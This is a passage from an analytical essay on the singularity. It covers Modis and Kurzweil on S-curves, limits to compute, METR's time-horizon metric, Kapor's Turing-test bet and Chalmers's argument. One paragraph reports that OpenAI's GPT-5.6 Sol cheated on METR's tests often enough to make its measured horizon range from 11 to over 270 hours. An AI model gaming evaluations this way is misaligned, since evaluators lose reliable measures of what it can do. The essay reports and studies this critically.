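Modis's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent and then pause for roughly a decade. There was no pause, and well over half of the people in those countries are online today. He has also counted "milestones" in human history, such as the domestication of fire and the internet. According to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an exponential trend would have produced new milestones of this size in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none appeared. His logistic curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances that included AI. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counts AI as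 a milestone and expects the following one around 2050 to 2052. If AI can count as the milestone due around 2033, it is hard to see what timing would have refuted the curve.

### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. In an exchange with computer scientist Jaron Lanier around 2001, Kurzweil described the history of computing as "a cascade of 'S-curves'". As one technology approaches its limits, the pressure to find another increases, and the successor starts a new curve before progress stalls. The sum of many S-curves can look like one long exponential.

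Modis answers that a series of S-curves can itself form part of a larger S-curve, which levels off when the supply of successors runs out. He proposes estimating an industry's position on the larger curve from how long its product generations last. In his model, generations last longest around the middle of the curve and become shorter towards its end. When new generations arrive about three times as often as at the midpoint, the industry has used up about 87 per cent of its potential.

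Modis treats shorter generations as a sign that growth is nearing its end, while Kurzweil reads them as a sign of acceleration. Modis's own model also has short generations at the beginning of the larger curve, so the length of a generation cannot show which reading is right unless the ceiling is known. Modis applied the method to Microsoft Windows, taking Windows XP as the midpoint and expecting growth to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 later went six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

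A list of past handovers is not enough to support Kurzweil's reply. Any technology that has improved for a century will have such a list, because those without successors stopped improving and are left out. Better evidence would be a count of all technologies that reached a ceiling and the share of them that were replaced in time. Alignment Forum's *technological forecasting* reports that Béla Nagy's database of technology trends shows many technologies improving along similar lines to Moore's law, so computing is not an exception. But this doesn't establish how often a trend continues after the technology behind it is exhausted.

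Such a count would also have to include technologies that had no successor. Kurzweil concedes that transport has levelled off at the top of its S-curve, but he explains that communication now serves much of its purpose, so there is little pressure to find something better. He may be right. But no case can count against his rule if a technology with a successor confirms it and one without a successor is said not to have needed one.

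Evidence about a particular handover from one technology to the next would help more with a forecast for the next ten or twenty years. The successor should already work, it should be improving faster than the old technology on the same measure, and engineers should have some reason to think its ceiling is much higher. The Transformer met at least the first two conditions when it replaced the LSTM in language models, since its advantage grew with the size of the training run. The record for chips is less clear. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips between about 2011 and 2016, when he thought flat circuits would reach their limits. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but the processors that do most of the calculating are still largely flat. The industry had enormous budgets and was under pressure to find a successor, but neither guarantees that one will be physically possible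 when it is needed.

### Limits that slow growth and limits that stop it

A trend can hit a limit and continue more slowly. If AI needs more power stations, it may have to wait for them, but it can still reach the same level later. A limit that stops growth altogether threatens the singularity more, but only if it lies below AI++. Fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind discuss both kinds of limit in a position paper. According to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, they name training data, energy and hardware, as well as the laws of physics, and think a sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely, but add that runaway acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

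The cost of compute will slow its growth fairly soon. If Anthropic's spending on compute kept growing ninetyfold every three years, it would exceed the output of the whole world economy, well over $100 trillion a year, in less than six years. Spending growth has to slow before then, unless AI makes the economy grow faster than it ever has.

Slower growth in spending would not stop the growth of compute, however. If spending stayed flat from now on and computing power per dollar doubled every two years, compute would still grow a thousandfold in twenty years, compared with five years at 4.1-fold a year. A forecast that extends the present trend to 2045 would greatly overestimate compute, but someone who expected AI++ "eventually" would have little reason to change their mind.

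Electricity supply also mainly affects how fast computing power can grow. If the energy needed for each calculation halved every two years, a 4.1-fold annual increase in compute would still nearly triple the demand for power each year. In a little over two years, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts today would need 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A utility usually needs longer than that to build a power station and connect it to the grid.

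Chip factories also take years to build, and more processors are of little use without enough memory, because processors sit idle when memory cannot deliver data fast enough. Better chips can ease some of these shortages, but Thorstad notes that each improvement already takes far more research than it once did. The same delays could affect machines that design their own successors, since they would still have to wait for factories to produce the new chips.

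The supply of training data comes closer to being a limit that stops growth. Researchers estimated in 2022 that the best use of additional compute is to increase the size of the network and the amount of text in equal proportion, so a 4.1-fold increase in compute calls for about twice as much text. If developers double the amount of text every year, a supply a thousand times larger than what they use today would last only ten years, and the amount people write does not come close to doubling each year. The supply of human writing therefore limits this way of training, but not necessarily AI as a whole, because developers can choose better text, generate more of it with existing models, or let models learn from tasks whose results a computer can check. Whether data slow the trend or stop it will depend on how well these substitutes work, which cannot be predicted from past growth in compute.

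Exponential growth can change a great deal before it stops. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess uses a nuclear chain reaction to show that real exponentials always end. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, until the material runs out or the explosion blows it apart. Bess's objection to Kurzweil refutes the idea of growth without end, but the reaction he describes stops only after it has caused a nuclear explosion.

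### The ultimate physical limits

Some limits apply to any machine. No signal travels faster than light, so communication between distant parts of a very large computer is delayed. Erasing information also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at body temperature, according to a result the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. The DeepMind researchers add limits from mathematics. For some problems, each additional element doubles the work of finding a solution by known methods, so a machine with a million times more computing power could handle only about twenty more elements. Even if physics allows vast amounts of computation, the gains on certain tasks may therefore be much smaller.

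Some simple figures support David Chalmers's view that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, and light travels about three million times faster. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's minimum energy per erasure is enough for nearly 10²² bit erasures a second. Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts could in principle support several hundred times as many. Artificial systems can also be much larger than a brain, and a data centre that draws 1,000 megawatts uses fifty million times as much power.

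## What a curve of AI progress measures

Compute can be measured by counting calculations, but intelligence has no natural unit, so every chart of AI progress plots a substitute, such as a chess rating, a test score or the length of a task. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these makes a good vertical axis. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has a scale whose units always represent the same gain in AI ability. A test can show that one system is better than another without showing how much better, so whether progress looks exponential, steady or stalled depends partly on the choice of scale.

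### One history of chess, three curves

Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. In general, a lead of *d* points gives odds of 10 to the power *d*/400. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, on which adding points multiplies the odds.

Suppose a chess program starts 800 points below a fixed opponent and gains 40 points a year.

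| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 30 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 40 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, doubling every three years, and the share of points follows an S-curve that levels off at 100 per cent. All three columns describe the same program, and none is more correct than the others. A speaker can therefore plot the odds to show runaway progress or the share of points to show a plateau.

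Changing the scale does not change the date on which a system passes a particular landmark, as long as the new scale keeps systems in the same order. The program, for example, matches its opponent in year 20 in every column. Forecasts of landmarks are therefore safer than claims about the shape of a curve.

Chalmers acknowledges that his own argument for an intelligence explosion depends on how intelligence is measured. If the argument succeeds on one measure, he writes, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. On a logarithmic scale, each generation adds the same fixed amount, so the percentage gain shrinks each time.

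He answers by admitting only measures that match our ordinary sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean, that there will be AI far beyond the human level. He also suggests defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Steps of 10 per cent would reach that level in 49 generations, and plotting them on a logarithmic chart would not change that number. This definition protects the argument from a change of units, but it still relies heavily on intuition. People have some sense of what it means for one colleague to be cleverer than another, but very little sense of what "100 times" would mean, even if intelligence is a single quantity.

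### Exponential computing, linear results

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much extra computing power had improved performance in five fields. They collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing power used rose by a factor of 10⁸ and ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. In every field, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a roughly constant gain in performance.

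| Field | Gain for ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | temperature forecasts for three days ahead improve by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with the real molecule |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

The oil figure allows for drilling becoming harder as the easy wells ran out, which would have lowered BP's performance by 14 percentage points a year at constant computing power. Across the five fields, computing power accounted for 49 to 94 per cent of the variation in performance. Thompson and colleagues concluded that exponential growth in computing was affordable while Moore's law kept cutting its price, but that if the price stopped falling, each equal gain in performance would cost ten times as much as the one before.

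Thorstad uses these results to argue against the singularity. He claims that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in anything that resembles intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds absurd. And if intelligence grows this much more slowly than computing power, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

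But the result depends heavily on the five scales. In chess and Go, a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Ten times the computing power multiplies a chess program's odds by about four, so the odds rise roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.6. The computing power used for chess grew by 38 per cent a year and the odds by about 24 per cent, which is slower but still exponential. The other three scales have limits, so no machine, however intelligent, could have produced lasting exponential growth on them. The success rate of wells cannot exceed 100 per cent, so BP could not have gained 43 points three times from any starting point. A protein model cannot score above 100, and a forecast error cannot fall below zero.

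This reply weakens Thorstad's evidence but gives his opponents none of their own, since the odds of winning at chess are not the true measure of intelligence either. Part of the finding also does not depend on the scale used. Thompson's figures show how much more computing it took to get from the level of a strong amateur to that of a master, and how much more the next improvement will take if the relation holds.

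Thorstad anticipated the complaint about metrics and asked defenders of the singularity for a metric that shows consistent exponential growth. He said that no plausible candidate had appeared. He also asked them to explain why growth in that metric should proportionally increase the ability to design intelligent machines. Ten months after his article came out, a research group met the first request by supplying such a metric.

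### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In a blog post of the same title, METR (2025) explained that it measures tasks by length because AI agents often have the knowledge for each step but fail to string many steps together.

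METR describes its procedure on a web page it keeps up to date, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and checks the results automatically. Finally, it fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time humans took, and uses it to find the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

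If the odds of success halved each time a task got twice as long, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 67 per cent of one-hour tasks, 33 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be half an hour. These task lengths are the times humans need, and agents usually finish several times faster. The horizon also does not divide tasks neatly into possible and impossible. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

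The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the doubling time since 2023 as 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The old estimate's uncertainty range, 129 to 211 days, includes the new estimate, so the difference may be partly noise.

METR published its latest update, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. According to that report, the time horizon, or the length of tasks models can complete, doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If that rate continued, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 4,000 hours, or about two working years, by late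 2028. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would reach about 430 hours.

### How far to trust the curve

The time-horizon chart has become the favourite of people who expect very capable AI soon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to such systems. METR fits an exponential curve because that curve matched the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-curve because growth has not slowed and early data cannot show where a ceiling lies.

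The figures for single models are much less certain than the trend. A test needs some tasks that are too hard for the system, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Understanding AI reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and quoted David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

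OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated. According to R&D World, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. In its report on the model, METR (2026) acknowledged that the measurement depended strongly on how such runs were handled, and it endorsed none of the three numbers.

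Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor raises the whole curve without changing how fast it doubles. An error that grows with task length could distort the trend, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, but the published data do not allow a test of that.

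METR's curve assumes that equal multiples of human time are equally hard for AI. The statistician Fithian (2026) examined this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time almost everywhere else. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A small improvement could take a model through the 2-to-30-minute range and look like a burst of progress on METR's chart. The leading models passed that range some time ago, so it cannot explain the growth since then.

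The largest doubt is about the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be checked automatically. METR says agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the result as a whole. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error.

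Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed this in the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by adding tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of AI capabilities.

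The Russian technology site iXBT reports figures published by OpenAI from its own research work in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. A METR-type curve drawn through these percentages puts the 50 per cent horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in the autumn, which is rapid growth but still far short of a working week.

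In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right that the forecasts are too high, but the rate of progress is harder to judge because, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the percentages understate the progress. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

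METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, starting from very different levels. The chart is therefore decent evidence that the length of well-defined, checkable tasks that AI can do has grown exponentially for seven years. It meets Thorstad's request for a metric better than anything available when he wrote. His second demand has not been met. Every test that the models designed in November failed, which is a reason to take that demand seriously, since designing such tests is part of building better AI.

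### How a time horizon could become infinite

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a time horizon could go to infinity when a system merely becomes reliable on the tested tasks. Human time can therefore be a misleading scale, although it seems safer than Elo because an hour has a fixed length.

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, and call the length of task it has an even chance of finishing its horizon. If the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent, the horizon is 6.6 hours. At 1 per cent it is 69 hours, and at 0.1 per cent it is 693. If engineers cut the error rate from 10 per cent by one percentage point each year, the horizon rises from 6.6 hours to 13.5 after five years and 69 after nine, and becomes infinite in the tenth. A linear fall in the error rate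 thus produces growth close to the hyperbolic curve of a singularity in the strict sense.

The agent need not be perfect. If it solved nine tenths of the tasks at every length, its success rate would never fall to 50 per cent, so it would have no finite horizon under METR's method. Such an agent would be extremely useful, but it would not have to be more intelligent than the people who were timed on the same tasks. If the chart bends sharply upward in the next few years, the cause may be an intelligence explosion, or it may be that a few kinds of error have disappeared.

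### Kapor's bet with Kurzweil

Betting on a specific event also avoids the need to choose a scale. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, which hosts wagers about the distant future, lists it as its first bet.

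The two men agreed on demanding rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a Turing test. Judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its rounds, far more often than they chose the actual person. Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen in 56 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23 per cent.

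GPT-4.5 owed its score partly to instructions to play a shy young person familiar with internet slang. Without that role, judges picked it as the human only 36 per cent of the time. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the difference shows how much the test rewards playing a role.

The experiment does not settle the bet, which runs until the end of 2029. Two hours give a judge 24 times as long to probe a candidate's memory, catch contradictions and try problems that people find easy. The judges in San Diego were also students and paid online participants rather than a panel chosen for the purpose. Kurzweil's position is still much stronger than it was in 2002, when the best programs could not have passed for human for five minutes. If he wins, the result will show that a machine can pass for a person in a long conversation, which is how he proposed to recognise human-level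 AI. It will not show how fast machines can go beyond that level, because a candidate that seemed far more intelligent than any human would fail the test.

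## Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

A machine that passed for a person in a long conversation would support only the first of three premises in David Chalmers's argument for a singularity. Chalmers stated the argument in 2010, and in plain words it runs:

1. Before long, there will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
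4. So before too long there will be AI++.

He attached the words "absent defeaters" to every line. He wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to have to say which premise they reject.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought the later steps might take only years, but he preferred limits that a cautious reader could accept. The philosopher Jesse Prinz read these limits as estimates and inferred that AI++ would not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive. That does not follow, because something that will happen within centuries could happen next year.

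Kurzweil's forecast will be wrong if there is no human-level AI by the end of 2029. Chalmers's first premise could still be true even if there were none by 2100. This makes the premise harder to test, because nobody alive today can refute it by waiting, so it has to be judged on the arguments for it.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that a system with this capacity will use it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. The premises are therefore claims about what people and machines will be able to do. A nuclear war that ended all computer research would prevent a singularity without refuting any of the premises.

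### Human-level AI from brains and from evolution

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. In the emulation argument, he claims that the brain, like any other organ, is a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws. He also claims that within centuries people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. Because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour here, an emulation of an average brain would count as human-level AI.

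Several well-known objections to AI do not apply to this argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose hold that no computer program can match the human mind, and Penrose suspects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that the AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that if brains use such processes, engineers can try to build devices that use them too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that an emulation might have no mind, but it could still behave like the original. Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that something non-physical, which nobody could copy, intervenes in the brain. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this strong version.

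Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, doubted that anyone could soon emulate something as complex as a brain. Chalmers answered with a rough schedule, which he admitted was guesswork. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and one more for the body and its surroundings. The schedule shows how much his argument relies on a limit of "centuries", because the same argument with a limit of thirty years would persuade few neuroscientists.

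The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on Chalmers's article, pointed out that people may owe their existence to luck. Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose on most such planets. Human existence alone therefore cannot show that intelligence is easy to produce.

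One way to defend the argument is to adopt the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists. It favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. Suppose a million planets would have observers if intelligence evolves easily, but only one would if it doesn't. Someone who began undecided should then think it a million times more likely that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that this settles the question almost before anyone has looked at the evidence, which some find objectionable. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption.

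Octopuses evolved a good deal of intelligence separately from the human line. Human existence guarantees that our own ancestors evolved intelligence, but not that octopuses did, so their success is evidence that some of the steps toward intelligence were not very hard. This evidence doesn't show how hard the steps were before the two lines separated, or how hard it was to get from clever animals to people. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence could be exceedingly hard to evolve.

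Even if luck played no part, engineers could not simply run evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10²⁵. They estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second to simulate a billion years of that many neurons in one year. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. If computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, it would take about another century to reach the bottom of that range. Engineers could skip much of the work, since natural selection also shaped traits such as immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

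After reading them, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the first premise. Today the best support for it is probably deep learning, which neither argument mentions. The luck objection relies on the fact that any observers will find that their ancestors evolved intelligence. It does not apply to deep learning, because nothing guaranteed that observers would find that a network trained on text can write computer programs.

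### From human-level AI to AI+

Chalmers bases the second premise on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If people create human-level AI by such a method, they can soon extend it to produce AI+.

Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers observes, doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is similarly limited, because a better emulation is a more faithful copy, and even a perfect copy of an average brain has only average intelligence. Getting beyond that would take a further step, such as modifying the copy, running many copies together at high speed, or learning from them how intelligence works.

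The two premises therefore fit together awkwardly. Chalmers came to base his case for human-level AI mainly on emulation, the one method on his list that does not lead to AI+ by itself. He answers that emulated brains would help greatly in finding an extendible method. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about research, whereas we know from common experience that ordinary programs can be extended. This problem is less pressing now because developers are approaching the human level through machine learning, a method they have repeatedly extended with more compute, better data and better designs.

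The second premise has to cover the whole range of human ability, because human-level AI matches an average person and AI+ surpasses the most intelligent one. Chess gives a rough idea of how long it can take to cross that range. In the records collected by Thompson and his colleagues, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. At that rate, it would take about 35 years to close the gap of about 1,300 points between an ordinary club player and a world champion. This is within Chalmers's limit of decades, but far longer than the months or years that many forecasters now expect.

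An opponent could also argue that the human level happens to be the highest that people can build. Chalmers considers this possible but unlikely, and people have already built machines that play chess better than humans. He adds that people might also reach AI+ by enhancing their own brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants. He counts a brain with implants as artificial, but he expects the biological part to limit its speed, so enhancement would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

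### The induction from AI+ to AI++

The case for the third premise is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, whether human or machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. AI₂ is then a machine that AI₁ creates and that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ, AI₃ stands in the same relation to AI₂, and so on. The argument has three steps:

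1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Every machine in the series will create the next one, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never stops, it eventually reaches AI++.

The first step is true by definition. The argument depends almost entirely on the second, which Chalmers supports with the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a more intelligent designer is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

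Suppose AI₀ scores 100 and AI₁ scores 110, so δ is 10 points, and AI++ scores 10,000. The table compares three ways the scores could continue.

| Generation | Steps of 10 points | Steps of 10 per cent | Each step half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 115 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 117.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | just under 120 |
| 49 | 590 | 10,672 | just under 120 |
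| 990 | 10,000 | – | just under 120 |

The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because of cases like the last column. If each increase is much smaller than the one before, the machines can improve forever without passing a limit, here 120. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the fixed minimum increase. A machine that scores 115 exceeds its creator by only 5 points, so it does not qualify as AI₂. Since McDermott's case contains no AI₂, the second step of the induction is false, and the case does not show that all three steps could be true while the conclusion is false.

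This is logically correct, but it gives no reason to expect the machines to behave like the first two columns. Defining AI₂ as a machine at least 10 points better than AI₁ does not enable AI₁ to build one. The increments could still shrink as McDermott describes, and anyone who thinks they probably will should deny the second step. Chalmers accepts this and says the question is difficult.

The minimum step also gives little indication of speed. The series needs 990 generations to reach AI++ with steps of 10 points, but only 49 with steps of 10 per cent. If each generation took a year, only the second series would arrive "within decades". Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, which gives the faster series. He adds that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain, so each later step should take less time than the step from people to AI+.

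In other respects, his argument assumes less than critics often suppose. The steps need not continue for ever or hold for every kind of machine, since a hundred of them within one suitable type would be enough. The series could even start below human level, with a program that is poor at most things but good at designing better programs. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had described such programs, called "Gödel machines", in theory, but nobody had implemented them.

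Chalmers has a fallback argument in case intelligence levels off soon after AI+. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. The example is extreme, since a team of the same size would have to think roughly 160 million times faster. Much of the project's time went into building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking shortens that work much less.

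### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers sums up his position in a formula: self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation equals singularity. Self-amplification requires an ability that increases the power to create more of itself, correlation requires that other abilities people care about increase along with it, and manifestation requires that intelligent systems use these powers. Each part can fail, and he calls the failures structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, respectively. The manifestation obstacles are the defeaters.

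| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: upper limit | Human intelligence is already close to the highest possible | Unlikely, because evolution would have had to stop near the top by chance |
| Structural: no take-off | Higher levels exist, but people cannot build anything above their own | Unlikely, given the case for the first two premises |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each generation gains less than the one before | The most serious structural obstacle |
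| Correlation | Programming ability explodes, for example, but the ability to do science or make peace does not | An open question, though he expects enough abilities to follow |
| Situational defeater | A disaster or a shortage of resources stops progress | Possible, though energy should last for many generations of AI+ |
| Motivational defeater | People or machines decide against building successors, or stop others from doing so | The likeliest defeater |

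Chalmers also considers a designer who proceeds by small improvements and gets stuck, like a climber at the top of a foothill, where every path leads down. He thinks this is unlikely to stop progress near the human level, because there are so many ways to change a design, and because a designer who sees a better design far from the current one can move straight to it.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present an early version of the argument in New York in 2009 and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, gave no positive reasons for the premises and left it to others to disprove them. He also thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to the claim that something is true unless proven false. Most of these criticisms do not apply to the published article, which defines all three levels and argues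 for all three premises. One reader, who posted a link to the recording, replied that Chalmers had also defined the terms in the talk.

The complaint about defeaters is harder to dismiss. Chalmers excludes the empty reading, on which anything that prevents a singularity would be a defeater. If machines cannot design better machines, that is a failure of capacity, and his argument is wrong. But he allows that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and he thinks the choice will not matter much. It matters a good deal if a shortage of chips or electricity turns out to hold AI back. The argument would have failed if the shortage counted as a lack of capacity, but someone who classed it as a defeater could say that the argument was right even though no singularity happened.

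### The symposium of 2012

Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, traces the largest academic debate about the argument to a party at a consciousness conference in Tucson, where he and Chalmers agreed that it deserved a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The 26 commentaries filled two issues. By Chalmers's rough count, four held that a singularity was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. The remaining commentary, by Richard Brown, was about consciousness.

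AI researchers wrote three of the four favourable commentaries and two of the seven wholly sceptical ones. The contributors were not a representative sample, because Awret had invited some and others had volunteered. Those who accepted Chalmers's conclusion did not necessarily accept his argument. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, thought the laws of physics require a singularity, because only artificial intelligence could survive in a collapsing universe and steer it through its last stages. Four of the seven wholly sceptical commentaries hardly addressed Chalmers's premises.

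The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord did engage with them. He argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes more than ordinary computers can, and concluded that AI++ is out of reach. Chalmers answered that AI++ does not have to be such a machine, and his reply works whether or not human minds exceed ordinary computers. If they don't, then mice, apes and Einstein are all within the power of ordinary computers, and nothing suggests that Einstein marks the top of the range. If they do, as Bringsjord believes, then nature contains processes that exceed ordinary computers, and engineers could use them.

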